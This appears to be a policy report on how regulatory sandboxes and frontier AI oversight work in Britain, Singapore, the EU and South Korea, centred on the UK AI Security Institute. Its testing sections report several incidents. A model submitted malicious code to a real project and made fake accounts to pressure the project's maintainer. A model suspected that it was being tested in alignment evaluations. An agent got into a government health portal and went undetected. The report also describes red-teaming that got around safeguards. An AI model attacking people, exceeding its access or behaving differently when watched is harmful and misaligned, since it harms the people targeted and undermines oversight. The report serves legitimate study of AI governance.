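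Several results suggest that investors treated entry as a seal of approval. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and was statistically insignificant by the fourth. It was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officer's advice also helped.

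The FCA does not want to provide a seal of approval. It tells firms not to apply if they seek endorsement instead of engagement with the regulator. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) observe that entrepreneurs and investors nevertheless talk about the sandbox as a ticket to more investment.

If firms gain most from the regulator's seal of approval, that counts against the race-to-the-bottom view, because investors have no reason to value approval from a regulator that admits everyone. The FCA accepted about a third of applicants in the first year, and a looser policy would have made acceptance less valuable to the firms it admitted. A regulator can therefore attract firms by being selective, at least while investors believe that it is.

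The funding gain may partly reflect timing, since firms choose when to apply and some may have applied just when they were ready to raise money. Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in funding trends before entry, which makes this less likely but cannot exclude it. They measured sandbox firms' gains relative to other firms, so part of the gain may be money that would otherwise have gone to a British competitor. The study does not show that any company moved to the United Kingdom because of the sandbox. Because the scheme was only a few years old, they wrote in the 2020 version that it was too early to assess its effects on consumers or financial stability.

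### Attracting firms and learning about them

Hilary Allen, an American law professor and one of the best-known critics of sandboxes, argues that they put consumers and financial stability at risk to help an industry grow, and that countries competing to host fintech firms may drive one another to keep relaxing their rules. On this view, keeping tests small offers little protection, because the regulator acquires an interest in its firms' success. An official who has spent six months helping a company through the rules, in a scheme that ministers promote abroad, may find it hard to conclude that the product should not be on sale.

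Supporters reply that a regulator cannot write good rules for products it does not understand. Cornelli and colleagues argue that the FCA can use sandbox tests to spot risks and adapt its rules before a product reaches the mass market. Without these tests, a regulator may learn about a new product only after many people have bought it.

Both arguments are plausible, and the funding study tests neither of them. Judging the supporters' case requires knowing which rules a regulator changed after a test and whether it made them stricter or looser. This is hard for outsiders to find out, because firms send their final reports to the FCA, which promises to keep their proposals confidential. A regulator may therefore be unable to disclose which product failed a test, even if it learned a lot from the failure.

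### Singapore's treatment of crypto firms

Singapore's experience with cryptocurrency companies, most of which were never in its sandbox, gives some idea of what happens when a welcoming regulator faces a large failure. The Payment Services Act, in force since January 2020, offered crypto exchanges a licence when many countries had no law for them. MAS let existing firms keep trading while it considered their applications, but it was strict even then. About 170 companies applied, and by the end of 2021 more than 100 had withdrawn or been refused. In January 2022 MAS told crypto firms not to advertise to the general public.

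Several companies with links to Singapore failed later that year. TerraUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, collapsed in May. Terraform Labs, the company behind it, was incorporated in Singapore but had no licence from MAS. Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund that had operated from Singapore, went into liquidation in June. Hodlnaut, a crypto lender, froze its customers' withdrawals in August, months after MAS had approved its licence in principle. The failure of the exchange FTX in November cost Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, $275 million.

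MAS responded in stages. In 2023 it announced that exchanges must hold customers' assets in trust and could not offer the public incentives to trade. The largest change came on 30 June 2025, when MAS began requiring crypto companies operating from Singapore to hold a licence even if all their customers were abroad. MAS said it would rarely license companies with only foreign customers, but it continued to license exchanges that served people in Singapore.

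The 2025 rule applies according to where a firm is located, and MAS was willing to see firms move away. It had less to gain from companies that used Singapore mainly as an address, and it had to protect the reputation on which Singapore's much larger banking and investment business depends. Competition therefore led to stricter rules in this case, once a reputation for lax rules threatened that business.

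However, it took three years, and customers had already lost their money. The same pressure may also be weaker for AI. When a financial firm fails, newspapers report where it was based, and investors look more closely at other firms from the same place. If someone in another country misuses an AI model, the government that hosts one of the developer's offices may get no blame.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab

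In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a sandbox for AI products in any part of the economy. The scheme in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) would go well beyond the FCA's. It would exempt approved firms from particular regulations for a limited time, and ministers could then make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than an Act.

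DSIT proposed "red lines" that the Lab could never relax, and intends them to include consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Officials could end a pilot at any time, and people harmed by a product would keep their usual rights to compensation.

One of DSIT's examples shows how difficult these lines will be to draw. British regulations on medical radiation require a registered professional to take legal responsibility for each scan and its interpretation, so an AI system cannot read scans alone. DSIT suggests that the Lab could test letting it do so. Those regulations exist to protect patients, so they are hard to distinguish from the safety provisions that the Lab is supposed to leave alone. If AI reads scans more accurately than doctors, relaxing the rule might well save lives, but the red line would then have to protect patients'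 outcomes rather than the existing rule.

The government's economic case is weaker than it looks. DSIT expects companies in the Lab to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would otherwise. Cornelli and colleagues, who tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the quality of the firms, found an increase of 15 per cent. The 6.6 figure may partly reflect the FCA's choice of promising firms. DSIT also cites the FCA's sandbox as evidence that changing the law for participants brings exceptional returns, but the FCA mostly gave firms advice and a narrower authorisation.

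The power to relax laws did not yet exist in late 2026. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (July 2026) says ministers will seek it in the Regulating for Growth Bill. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (September 2026) promises the power will be ready to use in 2027.

The UK government has launched an advisory version of its AI Growth Lab for legal services, which it announced in June 2026 in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. Four regulators, including those for solicitors and for data protection, help companies understand how existing rules apply to their products, but all legal requirements stay the same. According to *AI Growth Lab*, the government's notice inviting applications, participants receive no funding, no regulatory endorsement and no "safe harbour" (protection from enforcement). Applications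 closed on 27 September, and the scheme runs until July 2027.

In *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, the law firm Howard Kennedy questions whether firms will join the lab, since a company can sell an AI legal tool without joining and gets no certificate if it does. It also points out that firms that join early may influence how regulators interpret the rules. That is useful if they bring practical knowledge, but competitors and clients who don't take part may want a different interpretation.

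### AI sandboxes in the EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other countries. Spain began early and chose twelve AI systems for its first round in April 2025. Companies can develop and test a system under a national authority's supervision before putting it on the market, and the authority then gives them a report they can use to help show compliance.

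The Act's duties continue to apply in an EU sandbox. The main concession is that authorities will not fine a company for breaching the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. Under strict conditions, developers may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest such as health. EU sandboxes leave governments less room to compete than the British proposal would, because no member state can exempt its firms from the Act. Member states could still compete by offering more generous guidance, much as they can differ in how they enforce the GDPR.

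Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, connects companies that use generative AI with specialist firms that test it. An earlier pilot had matched 17 such companies with 16 testers. The scheme aims to find out how to test an AI application in a hospital or a bank. It is closer to a testing programme than to the MAS financial sandbox, and it relaxes no rules because Singapore has no general AI law.

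All these schemes deal mainly with AI products in use, such as a tool for lawyers or a system that reads scans. A sandbox limits the harm from such a product by limiting how many people use it. This would not work for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one malicious user is enough, so a test with 200 customers could be as dangerous as a full release. DSIT nevertheless wants global AI developers to be able to apply to its Lab, and they could use it to seek exemptions once the United Kingdom has rules for their models.

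### The six questions

A sandbox's conditions bind only the firms that choose to join. They apply to the company offering the product, which for AI will usually be building on someone else's model. Each firm's testing plan includes criteria for success, but the public does not normally see the plan. The regulator checks the testing, which is a strength compared with rules that leave testing to the company. A financial firm that fails its sandbox test cannot expand its regulated business, while a company that does badly in Britain's advisory AI lab can still sell its product if it complies with the ordinary law. The financial model has influenced governments and investors, since more than 50 countries copied it and investors gave more money to the firms that took part, but there is no sign so far that a sandbox has led a frontier developer to make its models safer.

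## The United Kingdom: a leading safety institute without a frontier AI law

Most of the British government's influence over frontier developers comes from the AI Security Institute, and little comes from sandboxes. The institute's more than 100 technical specialists test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The institute was the first government body of its kind, and other countries have since set up similar ones, often with British help. However, no British law requires developers to cooperate with it, and Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. Labour promised one before the 2024 election, but by early December 2026 its ministers had not introduced a bill.

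### Plans for a law, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate and would first learn to test the models, because a government could not write sensible laws about something it did not yet understand.

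Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation of the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In office, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, but named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come the following year that would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

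Ministers changed course early in 2025. In January the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. In February the government declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration and, a few days later, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government's earlier definition of AI safety was broader and covered preventing and mitigating both accidental and deliberate harms from AI, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs. The institute continued its main work of testing frontier models.

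The Guardian reported the same month that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's administration. By June, the newspaper reported, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. The plan lapsed without Parliament seeing a text of either version. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026.

Burnham's government has talked about AI risk much more than Starmer's did. It gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said ministers would not rely on law alone.

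On 30 November Burnham proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants other governments to agree to these guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At home, he created a cabinet committee on AI and pledged to pass a cyber security bill already in Parliament, but he announced no bill for frontier developers.

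### How the institute gets access to models

The institute's agreements with developers are memorandums of understanding, which the government signed with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They are not legally binding, and they cover more than safety. OpenAI, for example, agreed to explore investing in British AI infrastructure and to share more technical information with the institute.

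Developers have practical reasons to cooperate with the institute. It has security staff, access to classified information about threats and no product to sell, so it can find problems that a company's own testers miss. A company can also tell customers that a government has tested its model. But the company decides which models to hand over, how early, and how much to reveal about its safeguards.

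The tests cover several kinds of danger:

- For chemical and biological weapons, staff examine whether a model can guide someone with little training through laboratory work.
- For cyberattacks, they give it hacking exercises and simulated computer networks to break into.
- For loss of control, they look for abilities and behaviour that would help a model escape human oversight, such as copying itself or deceiving its operators.
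- They also attack the developer's safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

Much of this work runs on Inspect, the institute's testing software, which it distributes for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

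### The tests of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to fully control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The simulation had no staff or security tools defending the network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

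A later test went wrong in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had live internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute said no harm resulted. In October it published an investigation that replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The episode gave the public unusually good evidence of how a frontier model can behave, but the government's own testers had left the model able to reach real people.

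The institute has also reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. More access would not solve this problem, nor would a law that only required companies to hand over their models.

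### What the findings have changed

The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite a government report. In September 2025 Anthropic said that one of the institute's attacks had led it to restructure its safeguards, because a simple patch would not have been enough. OpenAI said the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and that it had responded with engineering fixes and changes to its automated filters.

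Safeguards have also become harder to defeat. In December 2025 the institute said that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. It still found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Developers were also working on this problem, so the institute can claim only part of the credit for the improvement.

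A company would probably want to make these repairs once it knew about the flaw. Neither company said the institute had persuaded it to delay or cancel a release, which would be much stronger evidence of influence.

Other governments have copied the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Britain has influenced how governments test models, but it has had no frontier AI law for them to copy.

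### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it could ask this of the developers "because they're American companies".

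Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The next day Narayan told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to keep the institute's access. The talks included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

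The institute therefore needs the consent of the developer and, if the developer is American, the White House. A British law could require a company to cooperate, but it could not stop the White House from asking the company to wait. The company would then have to refuse one of the two governments or delay its British release until the American review ended.

### The ten gaps

On 18 November a committee of MPs from several parties, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that a company discloses its incidents, or that anyone acts when the company and the government disagree about a risk. The committee identified ten gaps:

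1. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No law gives it access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' claims about safety.
4. There are too few controls on training, on containing models, and on developers' own use of them before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.
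6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of holding anyone liable and obtaining redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The missing definitions may be the hardest gap to fill, and they affect most of the others. The institute could report that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but no official document specified whether three successes were too many. Without a threshold, a minister with the power to halt a release would have to decide each case under pressure, and a developer would have good grounds to call the decision arbitrary.

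Support for stronger powers goes beyond the committee. Members of the House of Lords had called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The committee did not think one new law would be enough and suggested five approaches that would work together: targeted legislation against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also noted that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British power to halt deployment could keep a model off the British market but could not recall an open-weight model that a Chinese company had already published.

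### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The closest thing to a British law on frontier AI is a clause in a cyber security bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules on protecting essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider using the bill against AI risks too, including loss of control and near misses that companies currently have no duty to report.

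A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment in the House of Lords. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for companies that do not comply. The government's stated purpose is narrower. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them.

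The clause reaches developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could fall within the law as a critical supplier. Because the rule is market-based, this would apply wherever the developer is based, even if it moved its offices out of London. But the clause covers the risks a model poses to essential services. It would reach a model that helps someone at home make a biological weapon only indirectly, if the same developer also supplied a hospital or power company.

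The clause leaves most of the detail to secondary legislation, on which ministers will consult industry. Ministers will have to decide which developers the rules cover, what tests those developers must run and when. Similarly, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, said the success of compulsory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Reporting also requires someone to notice the incident, and an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal went undetected for months.

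The bill was still not law on 5 December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require the services it regulates to submit a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. It does not yet set reporting deadlines for a frontier developer whose model behaves dangerously during training.

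Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such wide powers, because the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments. Smith also argues that Britain can't risk discouraging developers because it depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding the software flaws that attackers exploit.

### Technical standards and the letter to the Prime Minister

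In the October speech, Narayan said the institute would take a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. The government was to publish an initial view that afternoon of the areas where it wanted to see progress. Such a list places no requirements on developers, but it does show other governments where Britain would like to lead. Burnham later promised details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

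The institute is well placed to draft testing methods, since few other public bodies have tested so many frontier models. National standards bodies and legislators would have to turn those methods into rules, but widely used software might spread the methods faster. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect, the institute's testing software, could become the industry's normal testing tool if the government keeps paying for it.

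On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter, which the government published the next day. Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. It stressed its uncertainty but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

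The letter is the clearest example of the institute influencing British ministers. Burnham quoted it when presenting the four guardrails, and also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Some people at the companies had said governments needed to intervene. But the guardrails are a proposal to other countries, and the government's immediate request was for the companies to be transparent voluntarily. It also offered them the institute's help with testing.

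### Did competition for AI weaken the rules?

Britain has never had a frontier AI law, so it cannot have relaxed one to attract companies. The dilution claim has to be that ministers held back a law they would otherwise have passed, which would be the "political drag effect" that Vogel and Kagan described.

There is some evidence that Britain's ties with the United States contributed to the delay of its AI bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the relationship with Washington was a motive, though it relied on unnamed Labour sources. That September, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a technology agreement, and British ministers announced £31 billion of investment by American technology companies. OpenAI's memorandum with the government covered both investment and safety testing. But ministers also wanted to settle a bitter dispute over copyright, which would have slowed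 a broad AI bill in any case.

Burnham's ministers still describe AI as a source of growth. Narayan told Parliament that Britain should stay at the forefront of AI innovation while protecting the public, and the government is seeking powers to relax other rules through its AI Growth Lab. But ministers have also asked for legal powers over foreign developers, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about investment.

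Deferring to Washington did not protect the institute. Britain had postponed its law and declined to sign in Paris, and the White House still asked American companies to withhold their models. But on 9 October 2026, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, so a British duty to report incidents is now less likely to annoy Washington than it was in 2025.

Competition could even favour stricter rules in one part of the industry. Britain has a growing number of firms that test AI systems and check claims about them. They support about 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy, according to government figures that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The government estimates that the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. A law requiring independent checks would create customers for these firms, giving ministers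 who want the jobs a commercial reason to support it. The committee made a version of this argument, saying that Britain could become a leading exporter of such services.

### Would a binding law cost the institute its access?

The case against legislating is that the institute learns more through voluntary access than it would as a regulator. Companies may discuss a problem they only half understand with scientists who can't punish them, but they would deal with a regulator through their lawyers. A law might also lead developers to release their models later in Britain, or not at all, since the market is much smaller than the EU's.

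Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a binding law on general-purpose models and Britain does not. Even if that law explained the whole difference, the effect would be four releases in every hundred, and other EU laws on data and competition probably explain some of it. A British law might well cause extra delays, but these figures are not evidence that most developers would leave.

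The events of September also weaken the case for relying on goodwill. The institute had no legal powers that could have scared off a developer, and it lost access anyway. Cooperation has since continued despite the government's first move towards legislation. The institute tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November, three weeks after the government proposed its amendment. This is weak evidence that cooperation can survive legislation, because the amendment was not yet in force and Anthropic may have supplied the model before the proposal.

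A law could separate the institute's advisory role from enforcement. The institute could keep testing models and sharing its findings with developers in confidence, while developers would have to give a regulator a narrower set of information and could face penalties from it. Developers would still worry that what they told the institute would reach the regulator, so the law would have to say when that could happen. This arrangement would at least give the government legal powers to use when a company refused to cooperate.

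### Did expertise prepare the way for law, or replace it?

Narayan used the history of factory regulation to defend building expertise before writing rules. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. On this view, Britain has been right to hire scientists first. A law passed in 2023 might have relied on a measure such as the computing power used to train a model and missed dangers that the institute has since learned to test for. The October amendment would use what the institute has learned, and ministers now have staff who could write sensible regulations and check whether companies follow them.

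The British case also supports the view that seeking standards leadership dilutes AI safety rules. An Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors of 1833 the right to enter mills, but the AI institute has no comparable right of access to AI companies. For three years ministers could cite the institute when asked what they were doing about AI risk, which made it easier to postpone a law. Sunak's reason for waiting was that government did not understand the technology, and that reason has grown weaker with every model the institute has tested.

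The dates fit the second account better, at least until October 2026. Labour promised its law when the institute was less than a year old, then dropped the plan while the institute became larger and more skilled. The amendment followed a summer in which AI agents attacked real organisations and an autumn in which the institute lost access to new models. Expertise helped ministers understand those events, but the events themselves seem to have influenced them more. Whether law now follows depends on the regulations ministers write under the bill, and on whether they give the institute a right to test models before release.

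### The six questions

| Question | The institute's testing in 2026 | The cyber amendment, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | Yes, once ministers make regulations |
| Does it reach the developer? | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if its models serve essential services |
| Does it state what passing means? | No | Not yet |
| Who checks? | Government scientists | The government, or the developer on its orders |
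| What happens on failure? | The developer decides what to do | Sanctions for failing to comply |
| Has it changed anyone's conduct? | Yes, some developers and governments | No |

The institute is effective at checking AI models. Its findings have led companies to repair safeguards, and other governments have adopted its tools and set up similar institutes. But a developer can still release a model that the institute considers dangerous. In October, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but the government had no power to enforce that advice.

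## South Korea: a binding AI law in a country competing for the industry

South Korea has passed the kind of AI law that British ministers promised but never introduced. Its AI Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, along with an Enforcement Decree that sets the thresholds and procedures. The Act requires developers of the largest models to manage their models' risks and report to the government. It also commits the government to supporting the AI industry, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

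Officials called the safety duty for frontier AI a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). It was the first only among countries, since the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law on frontier models took effect three weeks before the Korean one.

### Which companies the Act covers

The Act applies to "AI business operators", meaning companies, public bodies and individuals that develop AI and provide it to others, or that offer products and services using someone else's AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

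A foreign operator with no address in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four tests. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, lists them from the decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (nearly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million users in South Korea over the last three months of the year;
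- an earlier fine under the Act.

The representative submits the company's safety reports and is the local contact for the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act.

### The safety duty for the largest models

Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose training exceeds a compute threshold, meaning a set number of calculations. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the California law, and adds two conditions: the system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The operator of a system that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the ministry.

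Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train their models, so any list of models above the threshold depends on outside estimates. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both companies have since released more capable models, which need their own estimates because a more capable model does not always take more computing power to train.

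No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote. Schwab and colleagues, who use the same figure, still counted South Korea as a middle power as of 30 July 2026, which suggests that none had reached it by then either. The strictest part of the Korean law therefore applies only to foreign companies, and the few models Park expected to exceed the threshold were all American.

Article 32 imposes no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous the model is. Park also notes that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the computing power it uses while answering, which the threshold ignores. The decree's two extra tests do not close these gaps, since they can only remove models from the list. A developer above the threshold can also use them to argue that its system poses no broad danger.

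According to the law firm Baker Botts, the ministry's safety guidelines offer several methods of calculating training compute and good practice on monitoring, incidents and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Park calls the guidelines rigorous but broad and ambiguous. Article 32 sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, so a company could report that its model is dangerous, describe what it did about the danger, and release it.

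### High-impact uses and labels

A separate set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields. These fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans, transport, public services and schools, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Operators must check in advance whether their product qualifies and may ask the ministry to decide. If it qualifies, they need a risk management plan, a way of explaining results, user protection, human oversight and records. They must also make an effort to assess its effect on basic rights, but face no penalty for failing to do so. Unlike EU law, the act bans no uses of AI outright.

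Under the ministry's guidelines, these duties apply to few systems. According to Park, the guidelines largely exclude systems in which a human makes the final decision. The ministry said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify, and the decree excuses those cars from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their sector.

The guidelines also affect whom the Act protects. Suppose a company develops hiring software and an employer uses it to choose between job applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, both the developer and the employer have duties to protect the applicants. The Korean guidelines classify the employer as a "user", so the employer has no duties and the developer must protect the employer. The applicants have to rely on the unenforceable impact assessment and some recommendations in the guidelines.

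The labelling rules apply to many more products. Operators must tell users beforehand that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must mark what generative AI produces. Inside an app, a logo on the screen is enough. Downloaded content needs either a mark people can recognise or a machine-readable mark plus at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a mark people can clearly recognise. But the Act does not cover the people who use these tools to make fakes, and they can often crop out a visible mark.

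### What a breach would cost

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users in advance, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. Ignoring the safety duty is not itself a ground, so the ministry could fine a developer for it only after investigating, finding a breach, and issuing a compliance order that the developer then disobeyed.

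The maximum fine is 30 million won. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003 per cent of revenue, or about 16 minutes' worth. The largest developers have many times that revenue. Under the GDPR, a company with revenue of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 40 billion won, more than 1,300 times the Korean maximum.

A developer would worry more about an order to suspend its service than about the fine. Ignoring such an order carries the same small fine, but a company with Korean customers, some of them public bodies, has other reasons not to defy a ministry. Korean regulators have shown they will act against a foreign AI developer. In February 2025 the data protection authority announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but it relied on privacy law, and the AI Act was not yet in force.

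The ministry has also promised not to impose fines until at least late January 2027, a year after the duties took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) adds that the promise extends to investigations, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Companies that ignore the duties have therefore faced little risk of enforcement so far.

### How the bills became stricter

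The government announced plans for an AI law in 2019, on the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Members of the National Assembly proposed eleven AI bills in the 2020–2024 session, and a subcommittee merged them in February 2023. The merged bill would have written the principle into law. Civil society groups objected, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause. The bill lapsed when the session ended.

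In the next session members proposed nineteen bills: five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly (Shin & Kim, 2024). The Assembly passed a merged version on 26 December 2024. Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that it had overwhelming support from both sides despite a political crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The final text dropped the "allow first" principle and replaced the term "high-risk" with "high-impact", which came from a Canadian bill.

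The safety duty for large models was probably also added after the merged bill of February 2023. Park traces it to the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and to a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, all of which came later than the merged bill. The South Korean government co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, and seven months later the Assembly made part of the summit's agenda binding. This is the best evidence from South Korea that a wish to lead can strengthen the rules.

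The wish to be early also produced a badly drafted law. Members of the committee in charge wanted to pass the first AI law, and the ministry wanted it done quickly. When the bill reached the Assembly's judiciary committee, the chairman said members should pass it and amend any unfinished parts later. Two of the law's labelling provisions largely repeat each other by mistake.

Park's less flattering explanation for the Act's wide scope is that the part of the ministry responsible for AI policy chose a law covering the whole economy partly to win control of AI from other ministries. This part of the ministry began as a postal and telecommunications regulator and had already extended its authority to internet services. Park is a law professor who advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later joined the presidential AI council that called for amendments.

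### How the ministry narrowed the Act

Companies and campaigners kept arguing over the Act after it passed. Korean internet companies such as Naver, which has about 63 per cent of the country's search market to Google's 30, welcomed the promised support but worried about the duties. Start-ups said the burden was too heavy and they were not ready. In April 2025 a member of the Assembly proposed a bill to delay enforcement for three years. The Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay, and the bill failed.

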